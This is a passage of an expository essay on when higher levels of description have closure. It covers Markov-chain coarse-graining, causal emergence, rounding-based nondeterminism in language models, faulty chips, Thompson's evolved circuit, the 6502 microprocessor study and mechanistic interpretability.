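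As with reference, it helps to widen the description, this time to include the firm's own computer. A physicist who found the private number there could decrypt the pay at once. If the firm has destroyed every trace of the number, the physicist would have to do the long calculation. Herzog and colleagues would call the deduction impossible in principle in that case, because they count the finiteness of the world as a matter of principle, while Weinberg would call it possible, however long the proof takes.

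Whether natural systems contain such barriers is an empirical question, as Herzog and colleagues say. They add that nobody can prove that a barrier exists in a given case, since scientists can only show that there is none, by finding the reduction. The difficulty with Huntington's disease is therefore weak evidence for a barrier, because ordinary ignorance would produce the same difficulty. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) extends the argument to the general lack of reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour, but also reviews methodological and conceptual problems that could explain this lack without any barrier.

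## When a higher level can be described without the lower one

The researchers Herzog and colleagues describe cannot find the connection between two levels, but people often manage very well without it. A programmer who writes `c = a + b` knows that the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, and doesn't need to know what the electrons in the transistors are doing. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) starts from this command and works out mathematically when it is safe to ignore the lower level. It proposes that any system, natural or designed, is running software if it has a higher level that can be described without the lower one.

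They say a higher level has closure if someone can predict its future as well from its own states as from the full lower-level detail. McKenzie treats closure as the mark of a well-defined level. To have closure, a level must include enough information. For example, the value of c after the command can be predicted from a, b and the next instruction, but not from the present value of c alone.

### A chain with four states

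Suppose a system is always in one of four states. At each time step it moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Such a system is a Markov chain. A coarse-graining is a rule that groups lower-level states into higher-level ones. Here it groups states 1 and 2 into A, and states 3 and 4 into B.

| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to A | to B |
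|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in A) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 (in A) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 (in B) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 (in B) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last two columns give the total probability of being in each group at the next tick. For A, this is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 from state 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 from state 2. Someone who knows only that the system is in A can therefore predict the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state. The same is true in B, where both states lead to A with probability 0.3.

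The higher level now has its own law, in which A is followed by A with probability 0.8 and B is followed by A with probability 0.3. This law does not involve the four states, and it can be used directly to calculate, for example, that the system spends 60% of its time in A in the long run. This is the only share at which the system leaves A as often as it enters A (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3).

If the second row is changed to 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, state 2 leads to A with probability 0.6, while state 1 still does so with probability 0.8, so closure fails. An observer who sees only A and B would find that A follows A about 71% of the time. But the figure is 73% if the system has just arrived from B and 70% if it was already in A, because a new arrival is more likely to be in state 1. Keeping a record of the past would improve the observer's predictions a little, but would never make them as good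 as those of someone who could see the states.

### Three definitions of closure

Rosas and colleagues' definitions also cover non-Markovian systems, whose next state depends on more than their current one. Let *Xₜ* be the lower-level state at time *t*, and let *Zₜ* = *f(Xₜ)* be the higher-level state that the coarse-graining *f* assigns to it.

*Informational closure* is about prediction. It requires that, for every number of steps *L*,

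*I(past of Z; next L steps of Z) = I(past of X; next L steps of Z)*

where "past" includes the present. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. In the original chain, the two sides are equal. In the altered chain, the right-hand side is larger, though for a single step the difference is only about 0.017 bits. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) uses informational closure as its definition of an emergent level.

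*Causal closure* compares two machines. Suppose that we sort all of a system's possible pasts into groups, putting two pasts together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The groups are called causal states. Together with the probabilities of moving between them, they form an ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the simplest machine that can generate the system's behaviour. One can build an ε-machine for *Z* using only the pasts of *Z*. One can also sort the detailed pasts of *X*, again according to what they imply for the future of *Z*:

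*x ~ x′ if P(future of Z | x) = P(future of Z | x′)*

Rosas and colleagues call the result a υ-machine (upsilon-machine). *Z* is causally closed if its two machines match state for state. In the original chain, both machines have two states, A and B. In the altered chain, the υ-machine must keep all four states separate. Even states 3 and 4 now differ, because from state 4 the system always enters A through state 1, whereas from state 3 it enters more often through state 2.

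*Computational closure* relates the ε-machine of *Z* to the ε-machine of *X*. If *Eₜ* and *E′ₜ* are the causal states of *X* and *Z*, it requires some coarse-graining *f\** such that

*E′ₜ = f\*(Eₜ)*

We then get the same result whether we group the data and then build a machine, or build the lower-level machine and then group its states. A scientist with the lower-level theory could simplify it to get the higher-level one.

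Rosas and colleagues prove three theorems about these definitions. The first is that informational closure, which compares amounts of information, is equivalent to causal closure, which compares the structure of two machines. The υ-machine makes only the distinctions among pasts that are needed to predict *Z* as well as possible. If the past of *Z* alone gives equally good predictions, the ε-machine of *Z* must make the same distinctions.

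The second theorem is that these two kinds of closure imply computational closure, provided that *Zₜ* depends only on the present lower-level state. The converse is false. Consider another four-state chain, in which states 1 and 3 always lead to A (with equal chances of state 1 and state 2), and states 2 and 4 always lead to B (with equal chances of state 3 and state 4). If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has a single state, and one can always get a single state by grouping everything together, so computational closure holds. But someone who knows the lower-level state can predict the next group with certainty. (Rosas and colleagues write that states 1 and 4 lead to A, which does not match their own table of probabilities. The argument is unaffected.)

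The third theorem connects closure with the lumpability of Markov chains. A chain is strongly lumpable under a coarse-graining if the higher level is also a Markov chain for all starting probabilities, and weakly lumpable if this holds for at least one set of starting probabilities. Under mild conditions, informationally closed levels correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states, and computationally closed levels correspond to weakly lumpable ones. Researchers can therefore look for closed levels with existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings. They will probably find few, since Rosas and colleagues describe lumpability as "the exception and not the rule".

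The name "causal" overstates the second kind of closure, because its definition mentions only probabilities, which don't by themselves show what causes what. A falling barometer helps people predict rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Rosas and colleagues accept that their definition guarantees something about interventions only if *X* includes everything relevant, and that otherwise it gives a best guess about causes. That condition is easier to meet for a computer whose complete state engineers can record than for a brain.

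Closure can also be trivial. If we put all four states of the chain into one group, we can predict perfectly that the system will stay in it. Pure noise also has closure, because no lower-level detail helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with these cases by comparing ε-machines, since a constant and a stream of noise both have one-state machines.

The Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers has a higher level that can be described without the lower one. At each step, the model picks one of *n* molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability *q*. If there are *z* molecules in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability *qz/n* and rises by one with probability *q(n − z)/n*. The molecules are interchangeable, so predicting how *z* will change doesn't require knowing which molecules are in which chamber. With 40 molecules, the lower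 level, which tracks the chamber each molecule is in, has about a trillion states, while the higher level, which tracks only *z*, has 41. However, the lower level is already a simplification because it leaves out how the molecules are moving. If most of the molecules in a real chamber happened to be flying towards the opening, predictions based on *z* alone would be briefly misleading.

Another example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which the connections between *n* artificial neurons store several patterns. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1). The input to neuron *j* is

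*hⱼ = Σ p(j, m) Z(m)*

where the sum runs over the stored patterns, *p(j, m)* is the value of neuron *j* in pattern *m*, and *Z(m)* measures how closely the whole network's present state resembles pattern *m*. The resemblances therefore determine the probabilities for the next step. With five patterns, five numbers are enough to predict the next five, however many neurons there are. But Rosas and colleagues knew which resemblances to calculate because they had used the patterns to set the connections. Someone who had only the connections would first have to recover the patterns.

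### Finding a level and naming it

The four-state chain fits strong reductionism well. Once we have the grouping, we can derive the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 by adding entries in the lower-level table. In Nagel's terms, the grouping is a bridge principle and the law of A and B is a derived law.

A reductionist can go further, because someone who had the table but had never heard of A and B could find them by looking for closure. There are fifteen ways to group four states, including two trivial ones that keep every state separate or put them all together. Of the other thirteen, only the grouping into A and B has closure, and after the change to the second row none of them does. This partly answers the harder version of the problem of definition.

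Trying every grouping soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Ten states have 115,975 groupings and twenty have about 52 trillion, while the 1,000-bit machine of the halting problem has more than 10³⁰⁰ states. Algorithms for finding lumpable groupings avoid this search, but most still need the table of probabilities. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that large ε-machines are hard to estimate from data. Their theory also assumes that a system's statistics stay the same over time, but a computer's statistics change when someone installs a new program.

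Opponents of strong reductionism can reply that nobody can learn from the table what A and B stand for. They might be "employed" and "unemployed", or "dry" and "wet", and the same law would hold. Likewise, a search for closed levels in the payroll computer might uncover the multiplication, but not the fact that it is about wages. Closure can lead us to the structure of a program's conceptual model, but it does not answer the argument from reference, which was about subject matter.

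Closure also misses some concepts that matter to users. For example, we could group all the states of a chess program into those with a checkmate on the board and those without. This level is not closed, because some positions without checkmate are one move away from it and others are not. A level that includes the position of every piece, whose turn it is and a few other facts comes much closer to closure. "Checkmate" is a name for certain states of that richer level. Someone searching only for closed levels would have no reason to invent the concept, but they might if they also considered which states end a game.

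*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a tradition in which an explanation is valid if its states match those of the system's ε-machine, so that no lower-level detail would improve its predictions. This is a good test of whether an explanation leaves out anything relevant. But people may not be able to use an explanation that passes, because an ε-machine can have billions of states or infinitely many.

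### Whether a higher level can contain more information

If a higher level is closed, its current state is as good as the lower-level state for predicting its future. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that a higher level can be better than the lower one. He and his colleagues introduced a theory of *causal emergence* in 2013, and his paper *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) argues that for some systems only a higher-level model uses the system's full causal capacity.

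The theory relies on a quantity called effective information. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) defines it as the mutual information between an experimenter's interventions and their effects, when the experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often. For a system with *n* states,

*EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)*

where *pᵢⱼ* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *qⱼ* is the average of *pᵢⱼ* over all starting states. Effective information is low when one state can lead to many others, or when many states lead to the same one. Grouping states can remove both problems. Causal emergence occurs when the effective information is greater after the grouping than before.

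Closure and causal emergence are different properties. In the original four-state chain, the effective information is about 0.38 bits for the four states and 0.19 bits for the higher-level states A and B. The higher level has closure, but it has no causal emergence by Hoel's original measure.

Aaronson explains the argument with a system of eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If we start in each state equally often, the system ends in state 1 seven times out of eight, so the starting state gives only about 0.54 bits of information about the final one. We can also group states 1 to 7 as A and call state 8 B. If we start in A and B equally often, the starting group gives one bit of information about the final group, so the higher level seems to contain information that the lower level lacks.

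Aaronson's objection is that the two calculations start from different probabilities. In the first calculation the system starts in state 8 one time in eight, and in the second it starts there half the time. If we use the same starting probabilities for both levels, the difference disappears:

| How often the system starts in each state | Information between exact states | Information between groups |
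|---|---|---|
| each of the eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| A and B equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The argument for causal emergence compares the top-left figure with the bottom-right one. Aaronson calls this a normalisation issue. He points out that anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group, and so can predict at least as well as someone who knows only the group. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that no calculation on data can increase the information they contain about something else.

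Hoel can reply that interventions need not follow the lower-level probabilities. He compares a higher-level description to a code for sending messages through a noisy channel. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a channel's capacity as the most information it can carry under any choice of how often to use each input. The eight-state system has a capacity of one bit, and an experimenter who uses all eight states equally often loses nearly half of it. The comparison is sound, but a lower-level description can also specify the better choice, which is to use state 8 half the time and any of the other states the rest of the time. Effective information therefore measures how well a set of labels suits an experimenter who uses them equally often. This is useful for designing experiments, but it does not show that the lower level leaves anything out.

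Hoel also considers a system in which every state leads to exactly one state and no two lead to the same one. Causal emergence is impossible there because the effective information is already at its maximum. The classical laws of motion for an isolated system have this property, and unitary quantum evolution has a counterpart of it. Hoel argues that even if the lowest level of physics were like this everywhere, his theory would still help scientists choose a level when the lowest one is unknown, noisy or hard to model. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a tool, but not of causal emergence as an argument against strong reductionism, which is a claim about what follows from the complete lower-level facts.

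Hoel responded to Aaronson, who stood by his criticism. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) argues that causal emergence does not depend on using effective information as the measure. However, some measures of causal strength can rise simply because a group of states is easier to predict than an exact state, and such a rise doesn't mean the higher-level description answers any one question better. From state 1 of the four-state chain, for example, the most likely next state has a probability of 0.5, while the most likely next group has a probability of 0.8.

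*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) calls the first version of the theory incomplete, partly because it relied on effective information, which Hoel now thinks underestimates causal emergence. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the new version to all of a system's levels at once. It classifies systems as "top-heavy" or "bottom-heavy" according to which levels contribute most to their causal workings, and finds that usually only a small fraction of the possible groupings contribute. Aaronson criticised the first version, but the data processing inequality applies to any theory. A new measure that favours the higher level must therefore measure something other than how well one can predict the same outcome from the same starting conditions.

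Like Sloman, Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes can exist without gaps in the physical ones. His example is that he scratched his nose because it itched.

### Rounding errors in language models

Ordinary computers have closed levels because engineers design them that way, for instance by using NAND gates that tolerate small errors in input voltage. The closure is approximate, because a large enough disturbance can still flip a bit. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) allows for both approximate and strict closure.

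Closure can also fail between two levels of software. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token at each step. Operators usually have it pick the next token at random according to these probabilities, but they can set its "temperature" to 0 so that it always picks the most probable one. Mathematically, the same model and prompt should then always give the same text.

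Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

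The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. If it adds another 4, it gets 1,230 again. But if it first adds the two 4s to get 8, and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. He and his colleagues took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers.

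Thinking Machines Lab traced the varying texts to the size of the batch, which is the number of requests that the server handles together. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that changes the rounding. When a batch is small, for example, the software may split one long sum among several processing cores to keep them all busy. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can decide which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results in that order, but the programs that language models use to produce text normally fix the order of addition for a given batch size.

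The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server produces exactly the same output, so the output varies only from the viewpoint of a user who cannot see the other requests. A wider description that includes those requests restores the missing information, as it does for Ellis and Drossel's transistor, whose control voltage comes from elsewhere. The mathematical description, which consists of the model's parameters, the prompt and exact arithmetic, lacks closure because the text also depends on rounding and on the order of addition. A description of the bits and instructions includes both, so finding the cause does not require a description of the electrons.

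He and his colleagues rewrote the relevant programs so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version reduced that to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for the varying outputs and builds on the fix in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The fix doesn't guarantee the same text on every kind of machine, because a different chip or software version may still round differently.

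Rounding can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and has its parameters adjusted to raise the scores. Usually one program generates the answers and another adjusts the parameters, and the two may compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for this mismatch, its scores collapsed partway through. When the two programs computed exactly the same probabilities, training went smoothly without a correction.

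### Chips that make mistakes

All of this assumes that chips carry out their instructions correctly, and a few do not. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor core at Facebook that gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The core reported no error, and engineers found the fault only after files had gone missing. The faulty core runs the same instructions as a healthy one, so a description of the program alone could not predict the wrong answer.

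Such faults are rare on any one chip, but companies train large language models on thousands of chips for months. The chips regularly combine their results, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models (2023) estimated that silent errors would affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, and attributed six of them to silent errors. Those six include only errors that someone noticed.

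Google's engineers looked for faulty chips by running the same computation again and comparing the results. This works only if the level of bits normally has closure, so that identical inputs and instructions give identical bits. A difference is then evidence of a physical fault. If the results also varied for other reasons, such as a change in batch size, a faulty chip would be much harder to identify.

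### A circuit that needed its particular chip

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex made a circuit that worked without the usual separation between logic and physics. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells an engineer can connect in different ways by loading a pattern of bits. He wanted a circuit of at most 100 cells that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He started with random patterns, tested each on the real chip, and kept and recombined the best ones with small random changes, rather than designing the circuit himself. He gave the circuit no clock. After thousands of rounds of selection, the resulting circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

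Thompson then held individual cells at a fixed value to find out which ones the circuit needed. Holding most of them fixed had no effect. But a few cells mattered even though the logic diagram showed no chain of connections from them to the output. These cells presumably affected their neighbours in a way the diagram leaves out, such as through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. When he loaded the same pattern into a different part of the chip, the circuit worked less well, although the logic diagram was the same.

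The logic diagram therefore lacks closure for this circuit. Digital designers normally prevent this by using a clock that gives voltages time to settle, and by treating each cell as a switch with wide safety margins. Selection instead favoured anything that helped separate the tones, whether or not it would have worked on another chip. Ellis argues from multiple realisability that a program's logic determines the result whatever the hardware, but his argument applies only to machines engineers built to make it true. An explanation of Thompson's circuit has to include physical details that an engineer could safely ignore in the adder.

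## An experiment on a microprocessor whose workings were already known

Thompson found which cells his circuit needed by holding them at fixed values one at a time. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did much the same to every transistor of a commercial processor, and also tried several other methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They wanted to see whether these methods, given complete low-level data, would lead to the account of a processor that engineering students learn. They could check their results against textbooks, which neuroscientists can't do for the brain because nobody has a finished account of it.

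They chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A project called Visual6502 had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how all 3,510 of the 6502's switching transistors connect. In place of p-channel transistors like those in the adder's gates, the 6502 has another 1,018 transistors that are always on. Each pulls a wire's voltage up unless a switching transistor pulls it down.

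Jonas and Kording ran the chip in a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They simulated ten seconds each of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no circuitry for a joystick, so the data cover little more than the games starting up.

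A satisfactory result would have resembled the earlier account of the invented machine, from instructions and registers down through adders and gates to transistors.

### Wiring and activity

One analysis used only the wiring diagram. Its method, from Jonas and Kording's earlier paper *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), sorts parts into types by their location and connections. In the area around three of the registers, the types included transistors that store a digit, transistors that mostly act as inverters, and transistors that connect the registers to a shared set of wires. Engineers recognise these roles, so the analysis partly succeeded. But in 2017 Jonas and Kording called such results only "superficially impressive", since they do not explain how the processor works. They had also picked that area because they already knew the registers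 were there.

Jonas and Kording next treated each transistor's switch from off to on like the firing of a neuron. Neuroscientists often look for neurons that fire more when an animal sees a certain thing, so they compared each transistor's firing rate during *Space Invaders* with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. The paper shows five, none of which is directly involved in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording think the firing rates and the brightness probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to another.

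The experiment also measured correlations between 64 transistors with typical firing rates during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet assuming that the transistors switched independently gave very poor predictions of how many would switch at the same moment. Both results can hold because weak correlations add up. If every pair among 64 transistors had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the number switching together would be about four times (1 + 63 × 0.05) what independence implies. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. But the chip produces similar statistics from very simple interactions, so the combination reveals little about how neurons interact.

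Many brain recordings pick up the combined activity of thousands of cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these recordings by averaging the switching within each of five areas of the chip. The averages showed rhythms that differed between areas, and the strength of the rhythms fell with frequency roughly as a power law. The rhythms in the 6502 are by-products of a repetitive computation, but some researchers take the same power-law pattern in brains as a sign that the brain keeps itself close to a tipping point between order and disorder.

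They also used these averages to test for Granger causality. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Some results were correct, such as the finding that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Donkey Kong* the test wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

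The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once, over 100,000 time steps. It approximated their activity as mixtures of six signals, a number that Jonas and Kording chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the wire that indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. Jonas and Kording found these matches by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew, and without that list they would not have known what the six represented.

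### Removing one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording "removed" a transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all three games start | 1,565 | 45% |
| one game fails | 186 | 5% |
| two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| all three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

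It would be a mistake to call any of the 186 a *Donkey Kong* transistor, though a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might do so. The four-column adder shows why. Suppose a fault holds the carry into the leftmost column at 0 volts. The adder then gives 0 for 3 + 5, but it still gives 7 for 2 + 5, because that sum has no carries. A program that adds 3 and 5 fails and a program that adds 2 and 5 works, but the faulty part isn't specific to either program, since it carries a digit for any sum that needs one. Likewise, the other two games could reach their first picture without a transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong*, but a fourth game might need it.

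The experiment establishes a causal fact, since *Donkey Kong* would have started if the transistor had worked. Ellis and Drossel apply the same difference-making test to programs. The test identifies things an outcome depends on, but not what each of them does. For example, all three games would also fail if someone cut the power.

The 1,565 transistors in the first row are not useless either. Some may matter only later in a game, and forcing a transistor on has no effect while it would have been on anyway. Forcing transistors off instead could well have given different counts.

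What we learn from removing a transistor also depends on what the processor is doing at the time. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording used the same simulator and games, and disturbed transistors at many different moments. One transistor affected many others at one moment and very few at two earlier ones. Another affected none at the moment they examined, although it has wires leading to other transistors. Jonas and Kording say their removals would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation.

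### What the experiment tests

The low-level data were enough to predict the chip's behaviour, because a simulator built on the wiring diagram runs the games. The methods failed to provide definitions or explanations. The study tests whether these methods, used in the standard way, recover a known hierarchy from complete data. It does not test whether recovery is impossible, and Jonas and Kording do not claim that it is. They conclude that neuroscientists studying the chip "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

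The experiment also had no scoring method, so Jonas and Kording relied on their own judgement that the results fell short of a satisfying understanding. They already knew how the processor worked, and nobody attempted the task without that knowledge. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the study by calling for a formal definition of success. It proposes that a good summary of a circuit must preserve how the circuit computes its function, as well as which outputs go with which inputs. By that standard, a perfect simulator does not amount to an understanding of the circuit, because it does not summarise it.

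Jonas and Kording tried to work out how the hardware was organised. Suppes doubted that observers could take the further step of inferring a computer's *software*. Jonas and Kording did not try to find out which numbers in memory stood for the position of a barrel or the player's remaining lives, so their study is evidence about how hard it is to find a machine's structure and has no bearing on the argument from reference.

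### Looking for adders

Jonas and Kording suggest that better theories would have helped. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. Engineers who reverse-engineer hardware do this, starting from the same kind of wiring diagram. The tools in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) work on field-programmable gate arrays like Thompson's. They find arithmetic by looking for chains of carries, then group memory cells that share control signals, write a high-level description of the circuit, and check that it is equivalent to the designer's source code.

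Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, had a language model choose tools and propose formulas for what a circuit computes. They recovered high-level descriptions of all 30 circuits in a set from a design contest, and proved that each description matches its circuit for every possible input. One circuit has 830 input wires, and so about 10²⁵⁰ possible inputs, but it computes a sum of 13 products.

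For another circuit, the automatic tools found no formula. The language model produced some conditional sums, one of which was nearly right, and then chose tests of two inputs near a boundary. When the inputs added up to 511, they contributed 511 to the output, but when they added up to 512, they contributed −512. This showed that the circuit held the sum in ten binary digits and treated the first digit as a sign, by the same convention that makes the four-digit binary number 1000 mean −8.

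This is good evidence that structure can be recovered with the right hypotheses, but these circuits were easier to analyse than a processor. They had no memory, the researchers knew which wires were inputs and outputs, and the tools came with a list of likely functions. Tang and colleagues also tried 100 circuits for which they had only a complete table of inputs and outputs. They found a numerical description for 80 and only digit-by-digit logic for the other 20. Reliability is also a problem in the wider field. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Only 30 sets of data or software from these papers had been published, and only seven of those sets could be used to reproduce the key results.

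These engineers are solving the easier version of the problem of definition, since they already have the concept of an adder. Wang and Kording relied less on such concepts. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to tell from two transistors' activity whether one affects the other. They trained it on half of the 6502 and tested it on the other half. On a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.01, it scored 0.48 for *Donkey Kong*, while Granger causality and simple correlation each scored 0.13. It did about as well on the two games missing from its training data. But its training examples required Wang and Kording to establish the answers first by disturbing transistors, and a list of which transistors affect which does not show which groups of them form a decoder or an adder.

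### Whether the lesson applies to brains and language models

Another reply is that a chip is the wrong stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording agree that generalising calls for care, but they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. The difference could also make the brain harder to understand than the chip. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that describing a chip module by module might eventually reveal the hierarchy its engineers designed, whereas nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

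Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, extends the pessimistic reading to language models. Seol argues that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that researchers who study language models lack one too. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 50 million times the number of transistors in the 6502. Seol concludes that if researchers can't interpret the smaller system even with complete knowledge of it, the same approach is hopeless for the larger one. The point about theory fits the success of the engineers who knew to look for adders. The argument from size is weaker, because the circuit with 830 inputs had a short description even though those inputs have a vast number of possible combinations. Seol also groups methods that look for correlations with methods that intervene on a network, although the two provide different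 kinds of evidence.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) draws a more constructive lesson, that researchers should study a network at three levels: what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and which parts carry out that procedure. It argues that most work on networks has concentrated on the parts and neglected the problem. Under its approach, researchers studying deception in a language model, for instance, would first define what counts as lying for such a system and then look for the parts responsible. The definition would give them something to search for, as the concept of an adder does for engineers.

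A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, is more optimistic about the methods. Engineers design each level of a computer separately and deliberately hide its details from the others, so it would be surprising if single transistors corresponded to anything in a game. By contrast, training a model and learning in a brain both adjust a whole network gradually, according to how well it performs. The essay suggests that this ties internal activity more closely to the outside world, which would explain why researchers have found so many interpretable units in language models.

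The author offers this explanation as a guess. It rests on an uneven comparison, because researchers can give a language model thousands of texts that differ in one chosen respect, while Jonas and Kording studied the chip only as three games started up. Finding units that look interpretable is also not enough, since the transistors that responded to brightness looked interpretable too. The essay's better evidence is that researchers can predictably steer a model's output by changing the activity of chosen units. Still, the author thinks neuroscientists can find and use such units but surely cannot yet explain a language model's output as clearly as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

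## What carries over from written software to trained neural networks

Jonas and Kording could check their results against textbooks, but no such textbook exists for a language model. Its developers choose the training data, a measure of success and an architecture (the fixed layout of the network's calculations). Training starts with random parameters and adjusts all of them a little at a time to improve the network's score on the chosen measure. Nobody picks the individual parameters or decides what any of them is for.

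### A network as a compiled program

Researchers nevertheless often treat a trained network as a program to take apart. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares it to reverse engineering a compiled program:

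| Written software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| compiled program | parameters |
| processor or virtual machine | architecture |
| contents of memory while the program runs | activations |
| variable | feature |

Without the programmer's variable names, a reverse engineer has to work out which memory cells belong together and what they stand for. Olah points out that an instruction such as `y = x + 5` means little unless the reader knows what x and y are, and that their meaning comes from how the program uses them. Similarly, a parameter in a neural network controls how one activation affects a later one, so researchers can interpret the parameter only if they can interpret both activations.

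The comparison with written software also gives a reason to hope that people can understand neural networks. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody could learn what it does by trying them all. Ordinary programs also accept a vast number of inputs, but programmers can understand these programs because the code is far shorter than a list of its outputs. A model's parameters are a finite description too, though a very long one. Olah expects understanding them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

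Dividing activations into variables is harder than dividing memory. Suppose that a small network has two neurons that record whether a noun is plural and whether it names an animal. Here are two ways to store the same information:

| Word | Layout 1: first neuron | Layout 1: second neuron | Layout 2: first neuron | Layout 2: second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
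| spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spoons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In layout 1, the first neuron is 1 for plurals and the second is 1 for animals. Layout 2 stores the sum of those two numbers in one neuron and their difference in the other. With suitable parameters, the next layer can recover "plural" as half the sum of the two neurons and "animal" as half their difference, so the two networks give identical outputs for every word. In layout 2, a combination of both neurons, which researchers call a direction, stands for "plural", and neither neuron does so by itself.

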